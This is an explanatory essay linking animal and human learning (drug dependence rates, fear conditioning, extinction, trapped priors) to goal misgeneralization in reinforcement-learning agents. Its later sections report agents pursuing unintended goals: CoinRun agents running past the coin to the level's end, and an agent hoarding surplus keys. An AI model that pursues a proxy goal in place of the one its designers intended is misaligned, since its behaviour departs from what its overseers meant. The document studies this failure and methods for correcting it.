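The most detailed figures on what happens after people try a drug come from a large US survey. Drogriporter reports that it interviewed 43,093 adults, reached 34,653 of them again in 2004–2005, and used the standard psychiatric criteria for dependence. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011) analysed the people who had ever used each drug, and Drug Policy Facts quotes its estimates:

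| Drug | Users in the survey | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

About 85% of people who tried cocaine had not become dependent after ten years, which suggests that a first dose does not reliably create a goal that overrides all others. If it did, most people would take the drug again as soon as they could and become dependent within a few years. Many of the users had presumably taken it more than once, so one dose probably causes dependence in a smaller share of people than the table suggests.

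The figures are rough. Cougle, Hakes and colleagues (2016), in *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users*, note that such research usually relies on people's memories of their whole lives. The lifetime figure for nicotine is also far above an earlier one. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* reports that about 32% of tobacco users and 15% of alcohol users in a previous US survey had become dependent. The gap may be partly because the earlier survey counted people who were already dependent, whereas the newer estimates cover a whole lifetime. The surveys also used different editions of the psychiatric criteria.

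Dependence requires much more than desire. Someone may enjoy cocaine once, think about it fondly for years and never meet the criteria for dependence. The figures therefore show that a powerful reward often fails to create a dominant goal, though it may still create a desire.

### Repetition and competing desires

Repeated use seems to account for much of the difference, especially with nicotine. By the survey's estimates, over three-quarters of the nicotine users who ever become dependent do so more than ten years after first use. A single cigarette can hardly have given them a dominant goal if dependence took that long to appear. Cocaine dependence develops faster, with about 70% of eventual cases occurring in the first ten years, but that is still ample time for repeated use.

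The learner's age and history affect how strongly it responds to the drug. *Translational control by eIF2α phosphorylation regulates vulnerability* found that 5 milligrams of cocaine per kilogram strengthened the connections to dopamine cells in adolescent mice, whereas adults needed at least 10. In Colom-Rocha and García-Fuster's second experiment, rats that had received both alcohol and cocaine in adolescence responded more to a single dose in adulthood than rats that had received neither. Neither drug alone had this effect.

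The risk of dependence also varies with people's circumstances. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* reports that cannabis and cocaine users were less likely to become dependent if they were older, richer or better educated, and more likely if they were unmarried. *Investigating predictors of problematic alcohol, cannabis, and nicotine use among legal users* found that impulsivity and dependence on other substances were the main risk factors among people who used all three drugs.

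One explanation is that a new desire competes with the desires a person already has. In the linear model from the cake example, suppose that one dose gives the idea of taking cocaine a value of 6. The person's world model predicts that taking it again would put a job at risk (−5) and upset a partner (−4). The plan's total value is −3, so the person doesn't carry it out, even though the desire is real. A rat alone in a chamber with a lever has no such losses to weigh against the drug.

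The survey results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Marriage and a good income may give people reasons to stop, but people who are less impulsive may also be more likely to marry and earn well. If competing desires explain part of the pattern, someone who never takes a second dose may still have a craving that other desires outweigh. If the person in the example loses the job for some other reason, the −5 disappears and the total rises to 2. The plan to take cocaine is then attractive for the first time, although the person hasn't taken the drug since the first dose.

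## One frightening event: how far fear spreads, and why it is hard to unlearn

A frightening event can leave someone afraid of things that had no part in it. In the most famous demonstration, *Conditioned Emotional Reactions*, Watson and Rayner (1920) set out to make a baby, "Albert B.", afraid of a white rat. At nine months he showed no fear of rats, rabbits, dogs or masks, but he cried when someone struck a steel bar with a hammer behind him.

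When Albert was eleven months old, the experimenters struck the bar twice, each time just as he touched the rat. A week later he hesitated to touch it. After five more pairings of rat and noise, seven in all, he cried as soon as he saw the rat and crawled away.

Five days later, Albert also shrank from a rabbit, a dog and a sealskin coat, and less strongly from cotton wool. He avoided a Santa Claus mask and Watson's hair, but happily played with the hair of two other observers. This is goal misgeneralization in Byrnes's sense, because Albert had come to avoid coats and masks that had never harmed him.

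The Albert experiment is weak evidence, though, because it tested only one child, and no second child heard the same noises without the rat. Watson and Rayner pointed out that Albert still played with his blocks, so the fear had not spread to everything. But they had hidden the blocks whenever they made the noise and had used them to soothe him. They later paired the noise with the rat twice more and with the rabbit and the dog once each, and the dog also barked loudly in his face, so his later reactions to the rabbit and dog weren't purely fear that had spread from the rat.

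The last test came 31 days later. Albert still avoided the coat and the mask, which the experimenters had never paired with the noise, but he also reached out and handled the rabbit's ear. While filming, they repeatedly had to take his thumb out of his mouth before he would react. He left the hospital that day, so nobody tried to remove the fears. Harris, in *Whatever Happened to Little Albert*, calls the experiment "attempted conditioning". Beck (2009) notes that textbooks still cite it often, despite its poor methods and questionable ethics.

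### One shock in one place

Experiments on rats provide better evidence that a single event can be enough to teach fear, as in Miller and Domjan's one-session experiment with light and shock. In another common procedure, a rat explores an unfamiliar box for a few minutes and then gets one brief shock to the feet. When it is put back in the box the next day, it freezes, as rats do when they expect danger.

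A rat that is shocked the moment it enters a box later shows little fear of the box. The rat seems to need time to form an idea of the place before the shock can make that idea frightening. This fits Byrnes's claim that credit can go only to concepts already in the world model.

### Measuring how far a fear spreads

A *generalization gradient* is a curve showing how a learned response weakens as stimuli become less like the original. *A new approach for modeling generalization gradients* describes an early example, in which Guttman and Kalish trained pigeons to peck a key of one colour and then counted their pecks at keys of other colours. The pigeons pecked more the closer the colour was to the original. A learner with a steep gradient responds only to close copies of the original stimulus, while one with a shallow gradient responds to a wider range.

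Under the linear rule from the cake example, fear of a new stimulus increases with the number of features it shares with the frightening one. Suppose a frightening sound has ten small features, and a shock with a value of −10 gives each feature a weight of −1. A new sound with seven of those features then starts at a value of −7, and one with two starts at −2.

Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) measured gradients of fear in 19 people with panic disorder and 19 people without it. They used ten rings on a screen, from 2 to 4.7 inches across. For half the participants, a shock to the wrist usually followed the largest ring and never the smallest, and for the other half it was the reverse. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid, so the researchers played bursts of noise and recorded the strength of each blink. They then tested the eight rings in between, in pairs of neighbouring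 sizes:

| Ring | Stronger blink than for the safe ring, with panic disorder | Stronger blink than for the safe ring, without panic disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ring | Yes | Yes |
| Closest pair in size | Yes | Yes |
| Second closest | Yes | No |
| Third closest | Yes | No |
| Furthest pair | No | No |

After training, the danger ring had the same effect on blinking in both groups, so the patients' fear spread more widely but was not stronger. The table makes the contrast look sharper than it was, because it reduces a gradual curve to a yes or no, and both groups were small. But the curves also differed in shape, with fear dropping steeply in the comparison group and more evenly in the patients.

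### Animals, tools and invented categories

Someone with a phobia of injections may dread needles, nurses' uniforms and hospital corridors, though these look nothing alike. In *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear* (2011), Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar tested whether fear can spread through a category. They showed 24 people 40 pictures of animals and 40 of tools, each only once. For each person, a mild shock followed half the pictures in one category and none in the other.

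Within the first 20 pictures, people learned which category to expect shocks from. They also sweated more at pictures from that category. No picture appeared twice, so they must have generalized beyond individual pictures. In a surprise test the next day, they remembered the pictures from that category better than the others, including those that no shock had followed.

The experiment shows that people can learn to fear a category, but it doesn't show that one shock is enough. Participants had received about five shocks by the end of the first 20 pictures, and a broad rule was the correct one to learn. Dunsmoor and colleagues also acknowledge that tools tend to have more straight lines than animals, so people may have relied partly on appearance.

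*Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* describes an experiment that makes this less likely. Volunteers first learned two arbitrary categories through a matching task. The researchers then repeatedly paired one member of one category with a shock, and the volunteers came to expect shocks from the other members of that category too.

The linear rule can fit these results if "animal" is a feature whose weight increases after a shock. How far a fear spreads then depends on which concepts the learner has. Dunsmoor and colleagues suggest that someone who doesn't know that an object is connected to a threat will not come to fear that object. Learning more about the world can therefore let a fear spread to more objects.

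### Do anxious people generalize more widely?

Pooled results support the finding on panic disorder, but the difference is modest. *A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (2022) concludes that fear spreads further in people with anxiety-related disorders than in comparison groups, and that the particular disorder doesn't seem to matter. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, a 2026 plan for a long-term study, draws a similar conclusion from two meta-analyses.

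A larger experiment published in March 2026 found no such difference. Sobania, Härpfer and colleagues (2026), in *Are Fear Learning Processes Altered in Obsessive‐Compulsive Disorder*, tested 117 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, social anxiety or a specific phobia, and 39 without. They had preregistered the prediction that the patients would generalize more. Everyone saw five circles ranging from blue to green, and a shock usually followed the circle at one end. In every group, fear spread to the circle most similar to that one, and it spread no further in the patients than in the others, whether the researchers measured expectations, blinks or brain activity.

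None of the patient groups had panic disorder as their main diagnosis, so the result doesn't directly contradict Lissek and colleagues' result. Coloured circles may also be a poor test of social anxiety. In *Overgeneralization of conditioned fear in patients with social anxiety disorder*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) used neutral faces and paired one with an angry face and contemptuous comments. They report that fear spread too widely across blends of the faces in 26 patients.

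How far fear appears to spread also depends on how it is measured. *Contextual Fear Conditioning and Fear Generalization in Individuals With Panic Attacks* (Neueder, Andreatta and Pauli, 2019) compared 21 people who had panic attacks with 22 who did not, using places in virtual reality. Fear spread further in the group with panic attacks when measured by what they said, but not when measured by their bodily reactions.

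Some of the apparent spread of fear may instead be difficulty in learning what is safe. Duits, Cath and colleagues (2015) combined 44 studies and found that anxiety patients were more afraid than other people of stimuli that had never been paired with a shock. The patients in the rings experiment also rated the safe ring as riskier than the comparison group did. Greater fear of the safe stimulus would flatten the gradient even if no more fear had spread from the dangerous one.

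The idea that people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) generalize fear by meaning came from clinical observation, according to *Conceptual fear generalization in PTSD* (2020). An anniversary or a news report can bring back the fear from a war, although neither resembles the original event. It's unclear whether wide generalization helps cause anxiety disorders or results from them. *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning* notes that very few studies have tested whether it predicts later anxiety.

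### What makes a fear broad or narrow

A safe example can narrow a fear by showing which features don't matter. Suppose a growling dog bites someone, and the bite has a value of −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, "dog" and "growling" each get −5. The person then meets a dog that wags its tail and doesn't bite. The predicted value was −5 and the outcome is 0, so "dog" rises to −2.5 and "wagging" gains 2.5. A dog that neither growls nor wags its tail would now be half as frightening as before, while a growling dog would still be at −7.5.

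Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, studied how fear spreads in 104 people. Those who trained with only a threatening stimulus generalized their fear more widely than those who also saw a safe one. But seeing both stimuli misled some people, who inferred that larger meant more dangerous. They feared the largest stimulus in the test, which was new to them, more than the original threatening one.

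Beliefs about causes also affect how quickly fear forms and how long it lasts. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* describes experiments that paired a scream with either an angry face or a landscape. People learned to fear the face faster than the landscape and took longer to stop fearing it, presumably because an angry person might well scream. Similarly, someone injured in a car crash has reason to think cars could hurt them again.

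More intense events seem to produce broader fears, just as a stronger dose of lithium gave rats a broader taste aversion. Dunsmoor and colleagues found in 2017 that more intense shocks also made people's fear spread to stimuli less like the original one.

After the weaker dose of lithium, the rats' aversion soon narrowed, but an animal shocked in one place can grow more afraid of a similar place over a longer period. According to *Remote memory in a Bayesian model of context fear conditioning (BaconREM)*, animals tested soon after the shock usually fear the similar place less than the original, while those tested after a long enough delay fear the two almost equally. The usual explanation is that the animal has lost access to the details that distinguished the original place. In the paper's computer model, the simulated animal at first mistakes the similar place for the original and calms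 down only after noticing enough differences.

### Fear that comes back

The usual way to reduce a learned fear is *extinction*, in which the learner repeatedly meets the frightening thing and nothing bad happens. The fear often returns, which suggests that extinction doesn't erase the original learning. A rat that learns to fear a tone in one box and stops fearing it in another will fear it again in the first box. Psychologists call this *renewal*. In *spontaneous recovery*, which Ivan Pavlov described in dogs a century ago, an extinguished response comes back simply because time has passed.

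The linear rule gives one possible explanation of renewal. Suppose a person's fear of dogs has a value of −10, and a therapist introduces a calm dog in a clinic. Nothing bad happens, so the error is +10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the dog's value rises to −5 and the clinic's rises from 0 to +5. These add up to 0, so the person is calm in the clinic and learns nothing from further sessions there. In the park, the clinic's value no longer offsets the dog's −5, so the person is still partly afraid.

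Meeting a calm dog in the park would reduce that to −2.5, and each further new place would halve what was left. New places help more than repeated visits to the same one, just as variety helped more than repetition for the household robot delivering mugs. The rule also implies that extinguishing two feared things together should work better, because the expected outcome is worse, which makes the prediction error larger. Coelho, Dunsmoor and Phelps reported in 2015 that this reduced spontaneous recovery in people.

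Spontaneous recovery is harder to explain with the rule, since nothing happens during the delay to change any weights. The psychologist Mark Bouton explains it by treating time as a kind of context, so being tested a month later is like being tested in another room. On this view, extinction teaches the learner that the tone is safe here and now, but leaves much of the original fear intact. Similarly, if designers correct an AI's behaviour in only one setting, the original behaviour may return in others.

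Extinction can spread to related things, as fear does. In the experiment with invented categories, extinguishing fear of the stimulus that had come with the shock lowered people's expectation of shocks from its whole category, but extinguishing fear of a related stimulus worked less well. This is a problem for therapists, who can rarely use the original stimulus, such as the dog that bit the patient. Sleep may help extinction spread. Pace-Schott and colleagues reported in 2009 that extinction was more likely to carry over to a second feared stimulus if people slept before the test.

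Some researchers instead try to weaken the original memory by giving people the drug propranolol when they recall it. *Retrieval cues that trigger reconsolidation of associative fear memory* tested whether a word alone could make a fear memory vulnerable to the drug. The researchers expected the word "spider" to work for people who had learned that a spider picture meant a shock and a snake picture did not, but not if both pictures showed spiders, because the word would then refer equally to danger and safety.

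### Fears that confirm themselves

The writer Scott Alexander uses the term *trapped prior* for an expectation so strong that it survives any ordinary amount of contrary evidence. In Alexander's account, perception combines what people sense with what they already expect. Someone terrified of dogs who spends an hour with a placid Rottweiler therefore finds the hour terrifying, and may come out more afraid than before.

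A simple formula for such a mixture is:

felt fear = m × expected fear + (1 − m) × fear the situation itself would cause

Here m is the weight given to expectation. Suppose m is 0.9 and the person expects a fear of 10, but the Rottweiler alone would cause none. The person feels a fear of 9. If the expectation then moves halfway towards what the person felt, it falls to 9.5. At that rate the fear does fade, but it takes about fourteen calm meetings to halve.

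A real trap therefore needs something more. Alexander suggests that the brain pays less attention to the senses when an experience is too distressing, which would push m towards 1. He also suggests that panic is itself a bad experience, so an hour of it gives the person a new reason to fear dogs.

Byrnes proposes a more specific mechanism in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Some of the brain's learned predictors can also trigger the innate reactions they predict. If the sight of a spider leads a predictor to forecast a racing heart, the heart races and the forecast comes true. The error is zero, just as if m were 1. No innate circuit detects that garden spiders are harmless, so even thousands of encounters might not correct the fear. By contrast, a stale cake can correct the expectation that it will taste good, because its taste reaches the brainstem whatever the eater expected.

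Byrnes thinks similar pauses in learning can be useful. In his account of compassion, the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when those people are present, and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent. Otherwise, people might gradually learn not to care about absent friends, since harming them brings no immediate punishment. An AI designer who removed every such pause to prevent trapped fears might also remove useful ones.

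Some fears can be unlearned, even by people prone to anxiety. After Sobania and colleagues showed the danger circle 15 times without a shock, all the groups expected fewer shocks and startled less. They still reacted more to that circle than to the safe one, but the patients' fear had faded as much as everyone else's. However, the shocks were only unpleasant, and a severe phobia may not fade in the same way.

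### What exposure therapy suggests

Exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what they fear, is the standard treatment for anxiety disorders and the best available test of whether severe fears can be unlearned. In 1989, the psychologist Lars-Göran Öst reported on 20 patients with specific phobias who each had a single session, averaging about two hours. Ninety percent improved substantially and were still better about four years later. The study had no untreated group, but long-standing phobias seldom disappear that quickly without treatment.

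Success is less common across anxiety disorders in general. A 2015 review by Loerinc and colleagues found that about half of patients responded to cognitive behavioural therapy, which often includes exposure. Some of the others may have had trapped fears, but patients may also have avoided the exercises, had too few sessions, or improved in the clinic and relapsed elsewhere, so the failure rate doesn't show how common trapping is.

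Öst's results rule out the strictest version of the idea, in which harmless encounters teach a phobic person nothing. They fit Byrnes's version, which allows that carefully designed exposure can work. A therapist who starts with a distant spider and moves it closer only as the patient calms down may keep the reaction weak enough that the patient's body registers that nothing is wrong.

The psychologist Michelle Craske and colleagues have argued from treatment studies that how much patients calm down during an exposure session is a poor guide to who improves later. It should be a good guide if exposure works by calming them. Some patients seem to learn from an encounter even though they are frightened throughout, perhaps because they expected the spider to bite and it didn't. Their world model may be corrected while their heart is still racing, and that may be enough for them to stay in the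 room with the next spider.

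## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong object

Nobody knows everything Albert had met before the white rat, so any explanation of why his fear spread to a sealskin coat involves some guesswork. Researchers have much more control over a game-playing program, because they choose every level it plays and can train a hundred copies that differ in only one respect. But these programs learn slowly, over millions of steps, so they don't provide direct evidence about learning from a single event. Experiments with them can still show which features of a rewarding situation come to control behaviour when several would have worked equally well, and how an old goal affects the learning of a new one.

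### The coin or the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could use their skills in levels they had never seen, which a program can generate in any number. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent could play every new level perfectly without showing whether it was heading for the coin or for the end.

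In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* over 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at staying alive. In one level it ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

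The agents got no further training in the test levels, so they could only be corrected during the original training. When Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels, the agents missed it less often as the share rose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues read these results as showing that 2% was enough to prevent the failure. Even so, 2% of 100,000 levels is about 2,000 cases that distinguish the coin from its usual position.

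An agent can learn to pursue the coin without training on every possible coin position. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then went for it wherever it was. The agent had never seen a coin near the start, but it had seen enough positions to learn to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a correction that needed no rewards in the new levels. Their agent explored 50 of these levels, and an algorithm compared what the agent saw with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at a typical picture for each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent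 that pursued the average of both goals, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrives at its candidates.

### Two wrong goals in one agent

Each CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, a value function whose estimates the actor learns from. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues checked what each had learned. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

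They then changed the game so that the character could pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to keep moving right, but neither had learned that the goal was the coin.

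Inferring this agent's goal from its value function would have given the wrong answer, because the value function trains the actor but doesn't choose its moves. A model-based learner of the kind Byrnes describes uses its value function to choose between plans, so with this value function it would presumably have stayed at the wall.

"Keep moving right" may not be a goal at all, since it looks more like a habit than a desire. Koch and colleagues tried their formal test, which compares goal-seeking with goalless routines, on simple paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the place where the goal used to be came from a goal-seeking agent, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the test can't easily settle the question for CoinRun.

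In another of their games, an agent more clearly came to pursue an object for its own sake. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. In training, the agent had needed keys for every reward and had never had more than it could use.

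### What "yellow" means to an agent

Position can't explain every choice. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem that they put in a random place in a maze each time. When they then made the agent choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star, so it seemed to be choosing by colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked more closely at a version in which the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They first noticed that the agent often couldn't see the line. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a smaller maze with clearly visible objects, which cut each training run from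 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

They started with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial settings and which levels it plays. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, but many of the same agents chose the line when it was green.

The explanation seems to lie in how the agents receive images. Each picture reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find it using either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that relied on green went for the green line, while those that relied on red went for the yellow gem. When they trained 100 new agents in mazes with a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly. An agent's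 choice in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent preference for colour or shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice between two colour grids.

A designer who listed the features of the training object would probably write "yellow" and "line", and would not think of "bright in the green grid", so the list of possible goals can be wrong before training begins. Results from a single training run can also be misleading. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It differed from the others only in its random seed.

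### Agents with one goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. Their agents moved through 8×8 mazes with randomly placed walls. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an attempt ended after 200 steps. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue.

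The researchers trained 12 agents for 3 million steps each, one for each combination of shape and colour. They then made copies of each agent and trained them for another 3 million steps on a second goal, which could be any of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 more agents, or 108 in all, for the main analysis. Another 190 agents had a second, unrewarded object in the maze during some of their training, bringing the total to 298.

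Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They added the color green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. The agents in the main analysis had seen only one object at a time during training, so they had never needed to choose consistently.

The agents' choices were nonetheless fairly coherent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An agent that preferred a red cross to a blue ring, and a blue ring to a black plus, would usually prefer the red cross to the black plus as well.

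Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Brown and Young found an overall preference for shape, whereas Koch and colleagues found one for colour. Brown and Young attribute their result to the type of network they used, which earlier research had found to favour shape. Differences in how the objects were drawn may also have contributed, since drawing mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. Neither result supports a general rule that artificial agents go by colour or by shape.

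### Old goals persist and get in the way of new ones

Agents often kept their goals from the first stage through the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross was still strongly drawn to blue things and to diamonds at the end. It had met no blue diamonds in the second stage, so it could not learn that they no longer gave a reward. The household robot whose goal is to have mugs in the kitchen could keep that goal for the same reason if all its later training took place in the garden.

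The outcome was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained to reach a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the red cross by going to whatever was red, so it didn't need to learn much about the shape. In some runs with a shared feature, changing the goal didn't cause the usual temporary drop in performance.

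This closely resembles blocking, in which Kamin's rats learned little about a light because a noise already predicted the shock. Brown and Young also note a more mundane possibility, that neural networks tend to lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on, which might make any second goal weaker. But a general loss of learning ability would not by itself explain why the cross gained less value when the goals shared a colour than when they shared nothing, since both groups had the same amount of training.

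The order of the goals also mattered, mainly when they shared a feature. Crosses often had much less value if they came second. Agents that had trained on a greater variety of features also tended to pursue more of the objects in the tests, including ones that had never earned them any reward.

### Training as a move to the nearest line

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. An agent's network has 4.8 million adjustable numbers, but the method describes its goals with ten: one for each of the four colours and six shapes in the tests. The value of an object is

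V = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ten 0s and 1s recording the object's colour and shape, and w is the list of ten numbers that training changes. S is a fixed table that converts w into a value for each feature. It determines how quickly the agent learns about each feature, and how much training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. The multiplication then adds the value of the object's colour to the value of its shape.

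If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent will reach it is

P = e^V / (1 + e^V)

A value V of 0 gives a 50% chance, and higher values bring it closer to 100%. Simulated training changes w to raise this chance for the goal object. The method also gives a small bonus for unpredictability, with strength τ (tau), to stop the value from growing forever. The step size is proportional to 1 − τV, so training stops when V reaches 1/τ. In Brown and Young's best fit, τ is 0.698, so the final value is about 1.43 and the chance of reaching the goal is about 81%.

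Many different settings of w give the goal a value of 1.43. With two features they form a line, with three a flat plane, and with ten what mathematicians call a *hyperplane*. Training moves w straight to the nearest point on it, a step known as *projection*:

new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S old w) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the amount by which the goal's current value falls short of the value it should have. The rest of the formula divides that shortfall among the features, with more going to those the agent learns about faster.

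Suppose the goal is a red cross and there are only two features, red and cross, which the agent learns about equally fast. Training has to raise their combined value to 1.43. If both start at 0, each ends at about 0.72. If earlier training has already given red a value of 1, the shortfall is only 0.43, so each feature gains about 0.22, and cross ends at 0.22 instead of 0.72. If red is already worth 1.43, cross gains nothing.

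The real agents didn't learn about all features equally fast. In the fitted model, the learning speed is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, with smaller effects of each feature on the others. Starting all the values at 0 for simplicity, the formula gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
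| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

These are predictions rather than measurements, but they reproduce the main findings. The agent trained on a red cross values the shape more, and the one trained on a red diamond values the colour more. Learning about the red diamond first cuts the value of crosses from 0.97 to 0.36. If the agent learns about the cross first, the cross keeps most of its value, and the diamond's value is reduced instead.

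### How close this is to animal learning

The method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule from the cake example, with 1/τ in place of the reward. Both divide the correction among the features present and stop when nothing is left to correct.

Both predict *overshadowing* as well as blocking. In overshadowing, a prominent feature gains most of the value and a less prominent one gains little. Kamin's rats feared a light but barely feared the faint noise that came with it. Similarly, cross gains about two-thirds of the value in the first row of the table. The main addition is that training on one feature can change the value of an absent one, whereas the ordinary rule would leave diamonds at exactly 0 after training on a red cross.

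An unrewarded second object in the maze can act as a distinguishing case. In the formula for this situation, training raises the value of the goal's features and lowers the value of the other object's features. The more often the agent goes to the wrong object, the stronger this effect is. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the other object is a red diamond. If the features don't affect one another, red gains value only to the extent that the agent reaches neither object. Once the agent always reaches one of them, further training raises the value of cross and lowers the value of diamond, but no longer raises the value of red.

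The agents resemble animals in their pattern of results, but they learn much more slowly. They took up to 3 million steps to learn each goal, whereas a rat can learn to avoid a flavour after one illness. The formula describes the values an agent reaches after plenty of training and doesn't imply that it could reach them after one reward. However, the formula does make blocking and overshadowing more plausible in a faster learner that corrects its values in a similar way.

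### How well the predictions hold up

The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young disregarded attempts in which the agent reached neither. The researchers also measured its overall error on a scale where 0 is perfect, and compared it with simpler versions:

| Version | Error |
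|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Ignores everything but the last stage | 0.204 |
| Guesses at random | 0.368 |

Knowing an agent's earlier goals clearly helps predict its preferences, but knowing which goal came first adds very little. Order does affect preferences when goals share a feature, but it accounts for only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young suggest that their formula may not fully capture these effects.

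A more demanding test was to fit the method only to agents with one goal and then predict the agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that ignored earlier stages. So the effect of one goal on an agent helps predict the effect of two in sequence.

All the agents had the same type of network and training algorithm and played in the same kind of maze. No agent had more than two goals in succession. Each training history had only one random seed, which seriously limits the individual examples, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference. The averages over many agents are more reliable. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it could not represent an agent that wanted red crosses but not other red things or other crosses. The household robot has this kind of goal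 when it wants its owner to take a mug but not a shoe.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method for correcting wrong goals, which looks for levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one and gives the agent more of them. It relies on *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary program that picks levels with high regret will therefore move the cheese away from the corner, without anyone having to identify the corner as the problem.

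Ordinary training rewards a high average score, so an agent can end up with a wrong goal that barely lowers its score in training. But if the right and wrong goals call for different behavior in every later level, and pursuing the wrong one reduces the score by more than 0.9 out of a possible 1 each time, the agent's average loss will be more than 0.9.

*Minimax regret* training instead aims to minimize the agent's regret on the worst mixture of levels the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rules out goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions. An agent that plays every level as well as possible has zero regret on every mixture, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. An agent within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture, including the one it meets after training.

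The proof assumes that the adversary always finds the worst mixture and that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. A weaker result holds when the agent can't. The distinguishing levels must also be available during training, and the reward function must give the right scores in them. The last condition is hard to meet outside games, because designers writing a reward function are most likely to overlook unusual situations.

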